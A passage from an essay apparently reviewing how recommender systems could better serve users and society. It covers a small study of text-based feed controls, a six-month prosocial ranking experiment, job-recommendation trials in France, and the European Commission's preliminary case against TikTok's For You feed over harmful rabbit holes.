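The differences in effort and in films marked "interested" weren't statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the method didn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate reduction. Participants also knew when they had the new text box, and some were personal connections of the researchers, so politeness may have raised the ratings. The drop in films they had already watched is harder to attribute to politeness.

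The system learned from scores generated by the language model, not from users. MovieLens also consists mostly of well-known films, and the model's training data probably included text about them. New videos from unknown creators, which are the usual case on a social network, would be a harder test.

### Rankings chosen for the good of society

People can be satisfied with a feed that makes them despise their neighbours. For Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the main aim was to reduce that hostility. They recruited 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, and changed their feeds with a browser extension. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. Three came from a competition,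 and the researchers chose the first two in this table themselves:

| Ranking | What it did | Change in hostility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
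| Diverse Approval | Replaced them with posts likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added articles from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

The measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be with friends from the other party. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. American hostility has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party.

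Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. With that many outcomes, one borderline result could be due to chance. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and an earlier experiment on X found a similar effect, so the effect on hostility is probably real, if small. The experiment detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

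The rankings barely changed how much time people spent on each platform. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Fear of losing its audience is therefore a weak reason for a company to refuse to try these rankings, at least on desktop computers. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings removed posts people valued, or that news and unexpected opinions are unpleasant. Classifiers and lists of sources set the standard for the five rankings, much as experts did in FEBR, and none of the rankings used anything participants had said they wanted. Add News reduced hostility the most and also worsened people's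 experience the most among the results reported for single rankings, so a company can't assume that asking users will lead it to the feed that is best for society.

### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

Stated preferences can also fall short because people don't control the outcome. Bied, Caillou and colleagues studied this in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) with France's public employment service, which had two recommenders. One matched vacancies to job seekers' stated preferences, and the other predicted who would be hired.

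In their model, a vacancy's surplus Δ is how much better the job is than the least attractive job worth applying for. That minimum rises when the chance of being hired, p, is low, because failed applications cost time and morale. With the random part of people's tastes set to a scale of 1, the model gives

chance of applying = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

value of seeing the vacancy = p × log(1 + exp(Δ))

These are the results for three invented vacancies:

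| Vacancy | Surplus Δ | Chance of applying | Chance of being hired after applying | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio presenter | 2 | 88% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Office manager | 1 | 73% | 30% | 0.39 |
| Night receptionist | −1 | 27% | 60% | 0.19 |

The radio job ranks highest by applications and the night desk by chance of being hired, but the office job is worth the most to this job seeker. An application, like a click in Besbes and colleagues' model, shows only that applying seemed worthwhile, not how much the person stood to gain.

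Bied and colleagues ran two randomised experiments. In the first, job seekers responded better to a mixture of the two existing recommenders than to either alone. In the second, the researchers tested one recommender based on predicted applications and another that approximated the model's best ranking. Both did much better than the original two, especially in clicks and applications. The approximation scored only modestly higher than the application-based recommender on the model's measure of welfare.

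That measure comes from the same theory as the winning recommender, and the experiments weren't designed to test whether people ended up in better jobs. The small margin is still informative. Applying for a job takes effort and thought, so applications may be much better evidence of what people want than a few seconds of viewing. Correcting a reward is probably most justified when the recorded behaviour takes the least effort.

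### The European Commission's case against TikTok

Watching one more short video takes almost no effort. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission announced that TikTok's main feed appeared to break the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission objects to what it calls rabbit holes, in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to users who engage with them.

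The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that when somebody repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more, which can deepen anxiety or worsen an eating disorder. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time.

A reward that counts users' rejections can still favor videos they reject if it gives those rejections too little weight. Suppose a system adds one point for each second of viewing and subtracts 50 for each press of "not interested." A user watches weight-loss videos for 30 seconds on average and presses the button on one in ten, so these videos average 30 − 5 = 25 points. She watches cooking videos for 15 seconds and never rejects them, so they average 15. The system will keep favoring weight-loss videos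 unless each press subtracts more than 150 points.

The case isn't about removing videos. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately concentrated on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could look harmless individually but did damage through repetition. They also said that the "not interested" option stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

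The legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires large platforms to assess the risks that their recommenders create, and Article 35 requires effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In its 2025 assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm people even when each video is acceptable. TikTok says that its "dispersion" models break up runs of similar videos, but it doesn't say how long a run they allow.

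TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, because the dispersion models deal with videos that don't break the rules. The number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

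The Commission's findings were still preliminary on 24 November and it had not fined TikTok, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). TikTok can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

### Would the tested corrections be enough?

A survey like Meta's would only partly meet the demand for explicit preferences. A teenager with an eating disorder may truthfully answer that weight-loss videos match her interests very well. Asking how the last half-hour left her feeling would be better, although people in distress may be among the least likely to reply. Meta's survey model also builds on predictions of behaviour, so if TikTok adopted it, viewing time would still play a part unless TikTok removed it from those predictions.

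CTRL-Rec fits the demand more closely. A user could ask for no more weight-loss videos, and with a high enough w, her viewing time couldn't override the request. But she would have to ask, and few people change their settings. According to Infobae, a Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed the law requires. That option is much cruder than a typed request, so the figure may understate interest in better controls. Still, a safeguard that users have to find will probably fail to reach many of the people at risk.

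Repetition is harder for both methods to address because they score one video at a time. If the harm comes from the fiftieth similar video, the system has to consider the whole sequence. Carroll and colleagues leave to future work requests about the make-up of a whole feed, such as half of one type and half of another. Per-item centring wouldn't help either, since it makes recommendations more personal and a rabbit hole is already very personal. The "safe shifts" that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed could provide a baseline for measuring how far a user's feed has narrowed, but the evidence for them comes only from simulations.

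The prosocial ranking experiment is useful here mainly as a model for testing, because it showed that outside researchers can change live feeds for months and measure more than engagement. Its rankings had no effect on well-being, but they targeted political hostility, so we can't infer from this result whether breaking up runs of distressing videos would help.

None of these studies tested the Commission's most drastic proposal, dropping viewing time. Likes would still count, so a user who likes distressing videos could still get more of them. TikTok could test the proposal by removing viewing time for a random group of users, comparing the longest runs of similar videos in each group's feeds, and asking people how they felt.

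Such tests need care. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. In August, US senators demanded answers from the company over the death of a 16-year-old boy in that group. Testing new protections against existing ones would be easier to defend than withholding existing ones.

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. A feed that gave its survey score a weight of 0.2 would presumably comply, because it would not rely solely on engagement, but it would still rank the prank compilation above the pottery lesson.
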